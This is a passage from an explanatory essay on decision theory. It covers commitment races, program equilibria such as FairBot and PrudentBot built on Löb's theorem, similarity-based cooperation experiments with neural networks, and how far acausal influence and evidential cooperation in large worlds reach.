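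Martín Soto argues in *Updatelessness Doesn't Solve Most Problems* (2024) that updatelessness may make such races worse. He accepts that it is exactly what an agent needs if she only wants to do as well as possible as judged by her prior. But he thinks that in complex environments updateless agents will probably do worse on average, because of failures to coordinate and "trapped priors", which are early beliefs that later evidence can't correct. Suppose Joan and Peter each start out 90% sure that the other will give way, and so each commits to writing 9 whatever they learn. Even if both later work out that the other has done the same, they will still write 9 and get nothing.

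According to Soto, Yudkowsky expects superintelligent agents to be clever enough to avoid such waste and agree on an outcome that can't be improved for everyone. Soto hasn't seen a convincing argument that most of them would converge on the beliefs or ideas of fairness that make this possible. I think Soto is right that intelligence alone isn't enough. Splits of 9–1, 5–5 and 1–9 all avoid waste, so two very clever players can agree not to waste any money and still disagree about how to divide it.

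A stronger agent can lose less by giving in to unfair demands only some of the time. Suppose Joan considers an even split fair and can foresee Peter's number. If he writes 9, she writes 1 slightly less than five-ninths of the time, and otherwise writes 5 so that both get nothing. Peter can then expect slightly less than $5 from writing 9, so he would do better to write 5. Against people who write 9 regardless, Joan gets about 56 cents on average, and this policy beats always giving in unless more than 90% of opponents are stubborn.

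It also makes honest disagreement less costly. If Peter sincerely believes he deserves $6, Joan accepts slightly less than five-sixths of the time, so they lose about one deal in six instead of every deal. But Peter still expects almost $5 from demanding $6, so he gives up very little by doing so, while Joan expects only about $3.33. Each would therefore like the other to accept their idea of fairness, and has some reason to settle on a favourable one before thinking about the other.

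## Can agents that differ cooperate by inspecting each other?

So far, Joan and Peter have each had to guess how the other would decide. Instead, each could write a program to play for them, and each program could read the other's code before choosing. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term *program equilibrium* for a pair of programs where neither player can gain by submitting a different program while the other player's stays the same.

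Research on these games often uses the following payoffs, in which a lone defector gets 4 instead of the textbook 5:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3 each | Player 0, other 4 |
| **Player defects** | Player 4, other 0 | 1 each |

A player who cooperates gives the other player 3, and a player who defects gives herself 1.

The simplest program that supports cooperation checks whether the other program's code is identical to its own, then cooperates if it is and defects if it isn't. J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee each described such a program in the 1980s, and LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues call it CliqueBot in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner’s Dilemma via Löb’s Theorem*. If both players submit CliqueBot, each gets 3. If Joan submits anything else, Peter's CliqueBot defects and she gets at most 1.

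Tennenholtz used programs of this kind to prove a more general result, which *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) states for any number of players. Payoffs are possible in a program equilibrium if and only if the players could produce them with independent strategies and each player gets at least as much as the others could hold her down to. In this Prisoner's Dilemma, Peter can hold Joan down to 1 by defecting. So there is an equilibrium in which Joan always cooperates and Peter cooperates half the time, which gives her 1.5 and him 3.5. Mutual defection is an equilibrium too. Access to code therefore makes cooperation possible, but it doesn't settle which equilibrium the players should expect.

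### What one edit does to CliqueBot

Suppose Peter types out CliqueBot himself and names a variable "opponent" where Joan's version has "other". The two programs' texts no longer match, so both defect and each player gets 1. Howard wrote his version in the programming language BASIC and McAfee his in the notation of mathematical logic, so even the two original CliqueBots would defect against each other.

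The players could give each program a list of acceptable partners, but LaVictoire and colleagues point out that two programs could then cooperate only if their programmers had anticipated each other. The researchers wanted a program that could work out whether to cooperate with an unfamiliar program.

### FairBot

The program FairBot searches for a proof in Peano arithmetic (PA) that the other program will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if such a proof exists and defects otherwise. As long as PA proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

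It is less obvious what two FairBots do when they meet. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. Vladimir Slepnev showed in an unpublished draft of 2012 that they cooperate. Let A be the statement "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B the statement "the second FairBot cooperates with the first." The proof goes like this:

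1. If PA proves A, then B is true, because the second FairBot cooperates when there is a proof of A.
2. If PA proves B, then A is true, because the first FairBot cooperates when there is a proof of B.
3. If PA proves "A and B", it also proves A and B separately.
4. So if PA proves "A and B", then "A and B" is true.
5. PA can prove step 4 itself, because the argument uses only the two programs' code and elementary facts about proofs.
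6. Löb's theorem, which also drove the argument in *Troll Bridge*, turns PA's proof of step 4 into a proof of "A and B" itself. So PA proves that both programs cooperate.
7. Each FairBot therefore has the proof it needs, and both cooperate.

Step 6 uses Löb's theorem, and we can follow the reasoning behind it in this case. Let L be the sentence "If PA proves this sentence, both FairBots cooperate." Suppose PA proves L. Then PA also proves that it proves L, since checking a proof is mechanical. From these, PA proves that both FairBots cooperate, and by step 4 they do. So if PA proves L, both FairBots cooperate. This is what L says, so we have proved L. We can carry out the same argument in PA, so PA proves L, and both FairBots cooperate.

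This proof works even if the two programs have different source code. LaVictoire and colleagues note that FairBots written in different programming languages still cooperate. The two FairBots can even use different systems of logic, as long as those systems share a core strong enough for the proof.

### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates. This wastes money, because Joan could get 4 instead of 3 by defecting against CooperateBot. LaVictoire and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that the other program cooperates with PrudentBot and defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects. CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against it. FairBot meets both conditions, so PrudentBot and FairBot cooperate with each other, as do two PrudentBots.

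PrudentBot has to run the test involving DefectBot in a stronger system than PA, so it uses PA plus the assumption that PA is consistent. To show that FairBot defects against DefectBot, PrudentBot must show that PA contains no proof of the false statement "DefectBot cooperates". PA can't rule out such a proof, because an inconsistent system proves everything and PA can't prove its own consistency.

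LaVictoire and colleagues argue that exploiting a program that always cooperates need not be unkind, and they give a deliberately silly example. A person with a cold could benefit the virus by going out and infecting her friends. The virus could mutate and put her in hospital, with a small chance of causing a large outbreak, but it almost certainly won't. On paper, she is in a Prisoner's Dilemma with a CooperateBot, and nobody thinks she owes it to the virus to go out.

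### How long do the proofs have to be?

No one could run FairBot as described, because no general method can determine whether a statement has a proof. A real version has to stop searching at some point, for example after checking every possible proof of up to k characters. If k is 10, no proof that the opponent cooperates is short enough, so the program defects against everyone, including CooperateBot.

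It isn't obvious that the argument from Löb's theorem survives such a limit, since each step adds to the length of the proof. Critch (2019), in *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb’s Theorem*, proved a version that works for limited searches. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, use a simpler form of it. Let S(k) be a statement about programs with limit k, such as "both FairBots cooperate". The theorem has two conditions:

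- The proof system can show that, for all k above some number, S(k) is true if it has a proof of at most f(k) characters.
- f(k) eventually stays above some fixed multiple of the logarithm of k.

If both hold, then for all sufficiently large k, S(k) is provable. Two FairBots easily meet the second condition, because they accept any proof of up to k characters, so f(k) is simply k. When k is a million, its logarithm to base 2 is only about 20. (This form of the theorem also assumes that the work of expanding and checking a proof grows in proportion to its length.)

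So two limited FairBots cooperate if their limits are large enough. The theorem doesn't give the required size, and Critch and colleagues list keeping track of the necessary proof lengths as an open problem. Searching for a proof also takes a lot of computation. In a language with 50 symbols, there are about 10¹⁷ strings of ten characters, and each further character multiplies that number by 50. Critch and colleagues point out that the programs could check a known proof of mutual cooperation first and finish in a fraction of a second. But this works only if the proof applies to both programs, so the more freely two designers write their code, the harder it is to supply the proof in advance.

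It is also less clear whether PrudentBot works under these limits. LaVictoire and colleagues wrote that all their methods have bounded versions, but in 2022 Critch and colleagues still listed the existence of a bounded PrudentBot as an open problem.

People are bad at predicting what such programs do. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science students and faculty what two limited FairBots would do. After about five minutes of discussion, around 95% said that the searches would fail and both programs would defect. Critch and colleagues also describe a program that cooperates unless it can prove that the other program will defect. Two copies of it with large limits both defect, even though the program seems more generous than FairBot. The proof is the same as before, with "defect" in place of "cooperate". A proof that both defect would make both defect, so by the bounded theorem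 such a proof exists.

Another of their programs is closer to FDT's reasoning. It cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other program cooperates". Two such programs cooperate with each other. A proof that both cooperate would also prove the "if" statement, so the bounded theorem applies again.

### Running the other program

Proofs are little help with a program that nobody can analyse, such as a large neural network. Joan's program could instead run Peter's program to see what it does. But if Peter's program also starts by running Joan's, neither ever finishes.

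In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld proposed a solution, a program called the ε-grounded FairBot. It cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise it runs the other program and does whatever that program does. If Joan and Peter both use it, Joan's program may run Peter's, which may run Joan's again, and so on, until one of them cooperates outright. Every program further up the chain then cooperates too. If ε is 5%, the chain contains 20 program runs on average.

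Suppose Peter submits this program and Joan considers submitting DefectBot. Peter's program cooperates with probability ε, which gives her 4, and otherwise copies her defection, which gives her 1, so she averages 1 + 3ε. A program that cooperates gets her 3, so DefectBot is no better as long as ε is at most two thirds. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) gives this range.

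In the same note, he asks what happens if the players choose different kinds of program. A short proof shows that FairBot and the ε-grounded FairBot cooperate with each other. If FairBot cooperates, the ε-grounded FairBot does too, because it either cooperates outright or copies FairBot. FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates. So if there is such a proof, the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates, and by Löb's theorem the proof exists.

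PrudentBot needs a small change. The ε-grounded FairBot occasionally cooperates with DefectBot, so PrudentBot can prove only that it defects with probability 1 − ε. If ε is 5%, PrudentBot must therefore accept a 95% chance of defection as good enough. The table uses this version of PrudentBot:

| | Meets a reworded copy of itself | Meets FairBot | Meets CooperateBot | Meets DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
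| **CliqueBot** | Both defect | Both defect | Only CooperateBot cooperates | Both defect |
| **FairBot** | Both cooperate | Both cooperate | Both cooperate | Both defect |
| **PrudentBot** | Both cooperate | Both cooperate | Only CooperateBot cooperates | Both defect |
| **ε-grounded FairBot (5%)** | Both cooperate | Both cooperate | Both cooperate | Both defect in 95% of games |

Any two of these programs form a cooperative equilibrium: FairBot, PrudentBot, the ε-grounded FairBot, and the program that looks for a proof of "if I cooperate, the other program cooperates". This is much stronger evidence that cooperation is robust than cooperation between two copies of any one of them, because the programs work in very different ways.

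Simulation is harder with more players. With three players, each program has to simulate two others. If ε is 5%, each simulation starts 1.9 new ones on average, so their number can grow without limit. Simulating only one randomly chosen player avoids this, but a program that sees that player defect may not know whether the player defected first or was punishing someone else, and so may be unable to tell who deserves punishment.

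Cooper and colleagues solve this by letting all the programs read the same list of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε. If the count is zero, it acts at once. Otherwise, it runs all the programs on shortened versions of the list, so that the simulated programs have lower counts and the process must end. They prove that this can support any achievable payoffs that give each player more than the others could limit her to. They also show that without a shared list, programs that rely on simulation can't achieve all the payoffs in Tennenholtz's theorem.

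### One number in place of the code

Few agents can read each other's code in full. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) presents a model that requires much less access. Each player submits a policy, which receives only a single number for how much it differs from the other player's policy. A trusted mediator might supply the number, or the agents might be able to see that their policies come from the same code base.

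In the simplest example, a policy consists of a threshold. It cooperates if the number it sees is at or below the threshold, and defects otherwise. The number is the gap between the two players' thresholds plus some noise, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 and which each policy draws separately. If Peter's threshold is 1, Joan's options look like this:

| Joan's threshold | Joan cooperates | Peter cooperates | Joan's average payoff |
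|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 3 |
| 0.9 | 80% | 90% | 2.9 |
| 0.75 | 50% | 75% | 2.75 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 50% | 2.5 |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 1 |

If Joan lowers her threshold by 0.1, she defects 20% of the time and gains 0.2. But her policy is now less like Peter's, so he defects 10% of the time, which costs her 0.3. Raising her threshold doesn't help either, because she already always cooperates and would only make their policies less alike. So both choosing a threshold of 1 is an equilibrium.

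This depends on the payoffs. If a lone defector got the textbook payoff of 5, a threshold of 0.9 would give Joan an average of 3.08, so she would cheat a little. There are also other equilibria. Both could choose 0.3, cooperate 30% of the time and get 1.6 each, or choose 0 and always defect.

The paper's main theorem covers all two-player games. If a combination of strategies gives each player at least the lowest payoff the other can force on her, some measure of difference makes that combination an equilibrium. Players who see only a single number for how much they differ can therefore sustain the same cooperative outcomes as players with full access to each other's code. But the proof uses a measure that is 0 if both players submit exactly the intended policies and 1 if either submits anything else. This measure performs the same kind of exact-match test as CliqueBot, so a trivial edit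 would again end cooperation. The threshold example is better evidence of robustness because small differences in it lead only to small losses of cooperation.

A further theorem concerns which equilibrium to expect when the measure is more natural. The game must be symmetric, and each player's act must add a fixed amount to each payoff, as in this section's Prisoner's Dilemma. The measure must treat the players alike, be lowest for exact copies and give little information when it is high. If one equilibrium is then at least as good for both players as any other, it gives them equal payoffs, mainly because a player who was getting less could submit a copy of the other's policy. A lopsided bargain like the one in which Joan always cooperates and Peter does so half the time therefore can't be the best available equilibrium.

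### Can neural networks learn to do this?

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* also tests whether neural networks can learn such policies. The experiments use a more complicated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each action is a mathematical function. One target function represents full cooperation and another represents full defection, and a network cooperates more the closer its function is to the first. Each player gets −1 if both fully cooperate and −5 if both fully defect. A lone defector gets 0, and a lone cooperator gets −6. The networks see the average distance between their outputs on random inputs, plus noise.

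The researchers trained the two networks in turns, adjusting each to do better against the current version of the other. In 26 runs starting from random networks, the pairs generally ended in mutual defection, with an average payoff of −5.26. Each network learned to defect because its partner did not yet respond to similarity, so neither had a reason to start cooperating.

In another 28 runs, the researchers first trained each network separately to do well against an exact copy of itself and randomly generated networks. All the networks learned to cooperate when the measured difference was low and to move towards defection as it rose. The networks then trained against each other in turns, as before. In 26 of the 28 runs, they settled into partial cooperation. The average payoff over all 28 was about −2.77, a little over halfway from mutual defection to full cooperation. The two players' payoffs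 differed by only about 0.04 on average, as expected from the theorem about equal payoffs.

Networks can learn to cooperate from a noisy similarity signal, but they needed separate training first. They cooperated almost fully after that training, then quickly unlearned some of the cooperation. Training against random networks also doesn't teach a network to recognise a skilled opponent that will defect. Both networks in each pair had the same preparation from different random starting points, so we can infer little from the results about networks of different designs.

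### Following a third program

A commenter on *Logical Correlation* proposed contracts in which two programs follow the output of a third. These contracts can also rely on inspection. Reading each other's code helps the two programs find a third that both can run and confirm that both are ready to follow it. They then commit to its output before either has computed it. The commenter regards social norms as contracts of this kind.

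Suppose the truck owner and the carpenter find a program that takes the costs and benefits of the loan and the roof repair as inputs and outputs "both help" if both would gain. Both would, so they help each other, and the truck owner gains $50 and the carpenter $80. Each only has to run the program correctly and know that the other will follow it. They don't need to share a decision node, value the same things or reason in the same way about anything else.

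Once the truck owner knows that the carpenter will repair her roof, she can save $10 by keeping her truck instead of following the contract. So the contract works only if each of them decides whether to follow it before seeing what it says. Each could use a rule like FairBot's: "Follow the contract if I can prove that the other will, and otherwise don't help." Both then follow the contract, by the same argument as for two FairBots.

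Critch and colleagues suggest something similar for human institutions. Two organisations adopt internal policies that make each cooperate once it knows the other will. Each then inspects the other's rules, culture and staff, and both sign a statement that they will cooperate. The statement has no enforcement clause, but it gives each organisation the knowledge its own policies require before it cooperates. Critch and colleagues conjecture that a proof of Löb's theorem with this simple structure exists, but they had not found one.

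The parties still have to agree on a contract. Suppose again that the repair is worth only $15 to the truck owner. If both help, she gains $5 and the carpenter gains $80, a total of $85. A contract that maximises the total gain would require her to lend the truck and get nothing in return, because the total would then be $90 ($100 for the carpenter minus the $10 it costs her). She prefers the contract under which both must gain, while the carpenter prefers the one that maximises the total. If each can commit to their preferred contract before looking at the other's code, they are back in a commitment race.

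### Is similarity doing the work?

The programs in this section show that agents with different designs and limited computing power can cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. But a player who follows CDT could submit any of them. Suppose Joan follows CDT and knows that Peter has submitted FairBot. His program will read hers, so her choice causally affects what his does. His program cooperates if she submits FairBot and defects if she submits DefectBot. In the earlier notation, p is 1 and q is 0, even by CDT's standard. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* analyses the game from the point of view of the people who choose the policies, to avoid the dispute over Newcomb's problem.

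Similarity is neither necessary nor sufficient for this kind of cooperation. FairBot searches for proofs and the ε-grounded FairBot runs simulations, yet they cooperate with each other. Two CliqueBots defect against each other if they differ in even one variable name. Even two exact copies of a program will defect if the program cooperates unless it can prove the other will defect.

Similarity matters when policies respond to a measure of it, but only because they receive that measure as input. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* shows that if the measure always has the same value, and so carries no information, the game has only the equilibria it would have without the measure. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only equilibrium is then mutual defection, even if the players submit identical policies.

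A proponent of FDT can fairly object that this result assumes what is in dispute. The test for an equilibrium changes Joan's policy while holding Peter's fixed, but if Joan and Peter themselves reason alike, FDT says that Peter's choice of policy should change along with hers. The result therefore isn't evidence against acausal influence. Cooperation between these programs isn't evidence for it either, because they cooperate even when we assume that the players choose them independently.

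The proponent might also say that the two FairBots are an example of acausal influence, because neither program's act causes the other's. Their acts do depend on each other logically, which is more than Joan and Peter had when they approximated the same ideal theory in different ways. But this connection exists because someone wrote into each program a test of what the other will do. Two programs without that test could be just as similar and have no such connection.

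CDT and FDT still differ over timing. If Joan follows CDT and can rewrite her code before Peter reads it, she will turn herself into something like FairBot. If Peter has already read her code and she can still choose freely, CDT recommends defecting, because nothing she does now can change what he read. If she follows FDT, she will cooperate without having rewritten anything, provided that Peter's program has worked out what she will do. But it can work this out only if the code it reads includes everything that will determine her final choice. If she can reconsider afterwards in a way that her code doesn't reveal, FairBot will find no proof that she cooperates, and it will defect whichever theory she follows.

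## How far does acausal influence reach in practice?

For acausal influence to matter much in practice, it would have to hold between agents who merely resemble each other and can't inspect each other's code. Here are six cases, from the most alike to the least:

| Case | What they share | What differs | Causal variant of FDT | Evidential variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact software copies, same input | Program and input | Only location | Full influence | Full influence |
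| Copies, different inputs | Program | What each sees | Full if the difference never affects the decision, otherwise perhaps none | Usually strong |
| One person in successive weeks | Values, habits, most memories | Date, mood, track record | Only through reasoning that settles both weeks | Strong at first, weaker as the record grows |
| Like-minded voters | Goals and stakes | Beliefs and histories | Only if a shared argument settles each vote | Depends on what each knows about turnout |
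| Strangers | Human psychology, perhaps a culture | Nearly everything else | Probably none, except in very simple problems | Weak for anyone who knows how people usually act |
| Unknown civilisations | Perhaps a way of reasoning about choice | Bodies, values, knowledge | None, except with agents who share a decision node | Tiny for each agent, possibly large in total |

Only the first row follows directly from FDT's formula. The others depend on how someone draws the graph or estimates the correlations.

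### Copies

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith defends what he calls acausal control with an example from the first row. A deterministic AI system and its copy are far apart in identical simulated rooms. Each can send the other $1,000,000 or take $1,000 for itself, and each has a whiteboard. Whatever one writes, the other writes too. Even if offered $10 million to make the two boards differ, the system would fail.

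Carlsmith argues that CDT relies on the wrong numbers here. Suppose the system is 99% sure that its copy will take the $1,000. CDT then values cooperating at $10,000, based on a 1% chance of getting $1,000,000. But if the system cooperates, its copy certainly does too, and the system gets $1,000,000. Carlsmith sees no reason for the system to choose based on a payoff it shouldn't expect.

A follower of Lewis can answer that the $10,000 measures what cooperating would achieve, given whatever the copy is going to do anyway, and isn't a forecast. The whiteboards show how closely the copies agree, which neither side disputes. Carlsmith's example makes defection look very strange, but a defector can accept it without giving up any belief about the facts.

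Soares also cooperates with copies but describes the case differently. He takes "you" to refer to both copies at once, so neither controls the other. When two agents share only the part of their reasoning that makes a decision, he says this part governs them both. He imagines two people on opposite sides of a room who face the same simple game. They may do the same short calculation and reach the same answer. But if each had to draw a picture that would make a child laugh, with a bonus for identical pictures, their pictures would almost certainly differ, while exact copies would match on both tasks.

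The second row of the table is a harder case. A red hat on one copy and a blue hat on the other make no difference if the program ignores hats. Carlsmith also considers a light that tells one copy that the other has already chosen. Some people who saw the light would think that the other choice is settled, so they might as well defect. The copy without a light would never have that thought. If the light makes its copy reason independently 30% of the time, the degree of dependence is 0.7 from the other copy's point of view. That is enough for cooperation even with the textbook payoffs, but a more distracting light could reduce the dependence to almost zero.

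Carlsmith suggests that an agent facing Newcomb's problem could rehearse with play money. She could choose on a whim, spin around first or change her mind at the last moment, and see whether the predictor still got it right. He finds the case for one-boxing strongest when the predictor is right through all of this. Rehearsals would test more than a record of ordinary choices does, because the agent deliberately varies how she decides. But even small psychological differences would probably make two people's whims diverge. Carlsmith thinks the two should still cooperate if their choices match when real money is at stake, so a mismatch in rehearsal wouldn't rule out cooperating.

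### Next week's decision

In Yudkowsky and Soares's gym example, one person makes weekly decisions, and her successive selves are about as similar as two human decision-makers can be.

For the evidential variant, we can estimate how much one visit reveals about the next. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of an event by adding one to the number of times it has happened, adding two to the number of opportunities, and dividing the first sum by the second. The rule assumes that the weeks are alike and that she starts with no idea how often she will go.

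If a new member with no record goes in the first week, the rule gives a 2/3 chance that she will go in the second. If she skips the first week, the chance is 1/3. Suppose instead that she has been a member for 52 weeks and has gone in 40 of them. Going this week raises her estimate for next week to 42/55, or 76.4%, and skipping lowers it to 41/55, or 74.5%. Her choice changes the estimate by less than two percentage points because her record already provides most of the evidence that this week's choice could. In general, the difference after n weeks is 1/(n + 3).

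The causal variant excludes this kind of evidence. Her decision today influences next week's only if the same reasoning determines both. She may well repeat that reasoning if she goes because she has concluded that a few dozen visits are worth the effort, but if she goes because it is sunny, she has no reason to expect the same next week.

Gym attendance is also poor evidence that acausal influence exists. Going today can build a habit, make the next session less painful or create a streak the gym-goer doesn't want to break. A CDT agent would count these causal effects too. Yudkowsky and Soares exclude them by assumption when they say that their CDT agent always skips.

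### Ten voters

Ten different people can each pay $1,000 to vote, and each gains $1,000,000 only if all ten vote. Yudkowsky and Soares say that if the ten know that everyone follows CDT, none will vote unless they are "already convinced at the outset" that the others will.

A CDT agent needs much less than conviction. Let v be the probability that each of the other nine votes, independently of the rest. All nine then vote with probability v⁹, and voting pays when:

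> 1,000,000 × v⁹ > 1,000

This is true when v is above the ninth root of 0.001, which is about 0.46.

| Chance that each of the others votes | Chance that all nine vote | Expected gain, before the $1,000 cost | Better choice under CDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.002% | $20 | Stay at home |
| 46% | 0.09% | $922 | Stay at home |
| 50% | 0.2% | $1,953 | Vote |
| 70% | 4% | $40,354 | Vote |
| 90% | 39% | $387,420 | Vote |

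Ten CDT agents will all vote if each thinks the others are slightly more likely than not to vote. If we saw all ten vote, we couldn't tell whether they believed in acausal influence or were just optimistic about one another.

This is because the game isn't a prisoner's dilemma. If Joan stays at home, the other nine votes are worth nothing to her, so she gains nothing by free-riding. In the earlier notation, q doesn't matter. She needs only a high enough p, which can come from ordinary confidence in her neighbours.

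Suppose that each of the others independently has a chance m of settling the question by Joan's reasoning, and otherwise votes with probability v. If Joan votes, each of them votes with probability m + (1 − m)v. Influence changes her decision only if v is below 46% and this combined probability is above 46%. When v is 30%, m must be above about 23%, and when v is zero, m must be above 46%. But if either all nine share her reasoning or none do, and v is zero, a chance of only 0.1% that they all share it is enough. Ten members of one small party who have read the same leaflet might be close to this all-or-none case. Ten people who happen to want the same result are probably closer to the independent case.

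A different payoff would make a better test. Suppose that every vote gives each of the ten people $200, however many others vote. Joan's own vote returns $200 of the $1,000 it costs her, so a selfish CDT agent stays at home whatever she expects of the others. If all ten vote, each receives $2,000. With a degree of dependence d between Joan and each of the others, voting pays when:

> 200 + 9 × 200 × d > 1,000

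So d has to be above about 0.44. Turnout here would be evidence that people reason as if they had acausal influence, if we could rule out altruism and a sense of duty.

Carlsmith asks whether a voter on a causally isolated island could have a reason to vote because it would raise turnout elsewhere. He thinks this makes sense only if she should expect higher turnout when she votes for that reason, and he regards whether she should as an open empirical question. Abram Demski has warned that the more a person's decision depends on such calculations, the less it will correlate with the decisions of people who don't make them. Most people vote from habit, loyalty or duty, so someone who votes because of FDT may learn mainly that other people who use FDT are voting too.

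### Two strangers

Strangers are an even harder case, and people disagree about whether they have any significant acausal influence on each other. One sceptic hypothesises that the logical connection between any two living humans in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma is negligible.

Soares is more optimistic, because he thinks real people can share the decision-making fragment and that this is enough for cooperation. But he adds that someone still undecided about Newcomb's problem draws on her personality and whatever arguments she has just heard, so her way of deciding is much more her own. Most people are presumably more like her than like a settled follower of FDT, which supports the sceptic.

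Carlsmith is confident that people can acausally influence their copies, but he is more cautious about influence over anyone else. In one of his examples, somebody reads about prison camps in the First World War and hopes that the guards were kind. The reader and the guards have similar genes and many similar influences, so the reader might have a weak reason to be kinder today, as evidence that the guards were kinder then. Carlsmith doesn't claim that this reason exists. He treats the strength of such correlations as an open question and recommends avoiding actions that look stupid by ordinary standards.

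None of them has measured how far the influence reaches. The sceptic relies on how much people differ, Soares on how simple some problems are, and Carlsmith on thought experiments about copies. Those thought experiments don't show how quickly influence fades as the copies become less exact.

The rule of succession shows roughly what the evidential variant would recommend. If Joan knows nothing about how people play and regards herself as a typical player, she should put the chance that a stranger cooperates at 2/3 if she cooperates and 1/3 if she defects. With Yudkowsky and Soares's payoffs, she should cooperate. With the textbook payoffs, the expected payoff is 2 for cooperating and about 2.33 for defecting, so she should defect even under these assumptions, which favour cooperation.

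If she has already seen n other people play, her choice shifts the estimate by 1/(n + 3). After about a thousand observations, the shift is below 0.001, and she should defect even with Yudkowsky and Soares's payoffs. Once she knows how people usually behave, she can learn little more from her own choice. This would change only if the stranger resembled her more than the others did, and she would need a separate reason to think so.

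The causal variant ignores this correlation too, so Joan has influence only if she and the stranger share a calculation that settles both choices. This is possible if they both see that they gain from mutual cooperation and stop reasoning there. I think it is unlikely if they also notice that each could do better by defecting and then have to decide how to respond.

### Cooperating across a large universe

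A tiny influence over each agent could still matter if there were enough agents. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) applied this idea to civilisations we could never contact. The idea is now called evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL).

One argument that acausal influence reaches very far starts from the claim that the universe is probably vast or infinite, and so contains many agents who reason somewhat as we do but want different things. Some of them, like some of us, care about what happens outside their own region of the universe. If we take their values into account in our region, this is evidence that similar agents elsewhere take ours into account. Everyone could then be better off than if each pursued only their own aims.

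Acausal cooperation doesn't require anyone to return a favour directly. Oesterheld's *Invitation to comment on a draft on multiverse-wide cooperation* explains that an agent may help another that can never help it, because doing so makes it more likely that other agents, which it can never help, will help it. Those agents don't need to check what it did. As with a copy, it is enough to know beforehand that they reason similarly.

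In practice, Oesterheld recommends promoting ordinary cooperation, moral pluralism and moral reflection. He also wants to ensure that our descendants take part, since they should be better at working out what distant agents value. The Center on Long-Term Risk carried out some of the work on ECL, but states in its *Overview* of that work that the subject is not currently one of its research priorities.

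Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, turned the idea into a formal model. It has n players in separate parts of the universe. Each player has a type, t, which covers her values and circumstances. In the simplest version, the benefits from different players just add up, and a player of type t expects:

> utility she produces for herself + (n − 1) × Σ P(t′ | t) × u(t′, t)

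Here P(t′ | t) is the probability she assigns to any given other player having type t′, and u(t′, t) is the utility that such a player produces for her. The sum covers every type, including her own. When n is large, the utility she produces for herself hardly matters compared with the sum.

She does have to account for her influence on players of her own type, who share her values, because if they compromise too, they devote less to what she cares about. A compromise therefore benefits her only if her expected gain from other types exceeds her expected loss from her own type's compromise, with each type weighted by its probability. If she is certain that everyone shares her type, she has nothing to gain by compromising.

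Treutlein illustrates the possible gains with players who divide their resources between two values. Suppose that each player has one unit to spend and that the benefit to a value is the square root of the amount spent on it. The first unit of effort then does more good than later ones, which makes it worth spending a little on other people's values. If the two types have symmetric beliefs, the best even-handed deals are:

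| Chance that another player has the other value | Share each spends on the other value | Gain over no deal |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 41% |
| 25% | 10% | 5.4% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 0.6% |

Treutlein notes that as this probability falls, the gains fall roughly with its square, because each side expects fewer partners and each partner contributes less. The gains fall more slowly if the benefits grow with the logarithm of the amount spent.

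Treutlein represents the correlations with Wolfgang Spohn's notion of a dependency equilibrium. This is a joint belief about everyone's actions under which each player's action has the highest expected utility, conditional on her taking it. Treutlein proves that any definite plan that is at least as good for every type as an ordinary equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium. But every ordinary equilibrium is also a dependency equilibrium, including the one in which all players look after only their own values. The correlation is an input to the model, so the result shows that cooperation is consistent with evidential reasoning, but not that our choices are in fact correlated with anyone's.

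### Adding up a million weak links

The case for ECL is sensitive to how strongly the agents' choices depend on each other, as an example with invented figures shows. Joan can give up 1 unit to adopt a compromise that would suit a million distant agents, and she gains 0.02 units from each agent who does the same. If her degree of dependence with each is 0.0001, cooperating raises the expected number of cooperators by 100. Her expected gain is then 2 units, which is more than the 1 she gives up, so she should cooperate.

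Now suppose each agent either shares her decision node or is entirely independent of her, and that one in 100,000 shares it. Her decision determines what ten of them do, and she gains only 0.2, so she should not cooperate.

The answer changes because the average dependence is ten times lower. If one agent in 10,000 shared her node, she would again gain 2. In either case, the average has to be above 0.00005, and the total is the same whether a million agents each respond very slightly or a few respond completely. Nobody has a method for telling 0.0001 from 0.00001, which matters a great deal because the first is above that threshold and the second is below it.

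More agents would lower the threshold. With a billion, an average of 0.00000005 would be enough. But no number of agents helps if the dependence is exactly zero. Treutlein proves that when players' actions are independent, only ordinary equilibria remain, even for players who reason evidentially. Zero dependence is a serious possibility under the causal variant, because agents with different values have different nodes under FDT's formula. The agents most likely to share Joan's node are her exact copies, and they want what she wants, so she has nothing to trade with them.

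Defenders reply that such agents may still face the same abstract question of whether to adopt a policy of cooperating with others who reason similarly. If their answer to that question determines what they do, their values needn't match. This is the ten voters argument on a much larger scale, and it requires more, since the voters at least want the same result. The evidential variant requires less, because even a weak common influence on how minds come to reason would produce some correlation.

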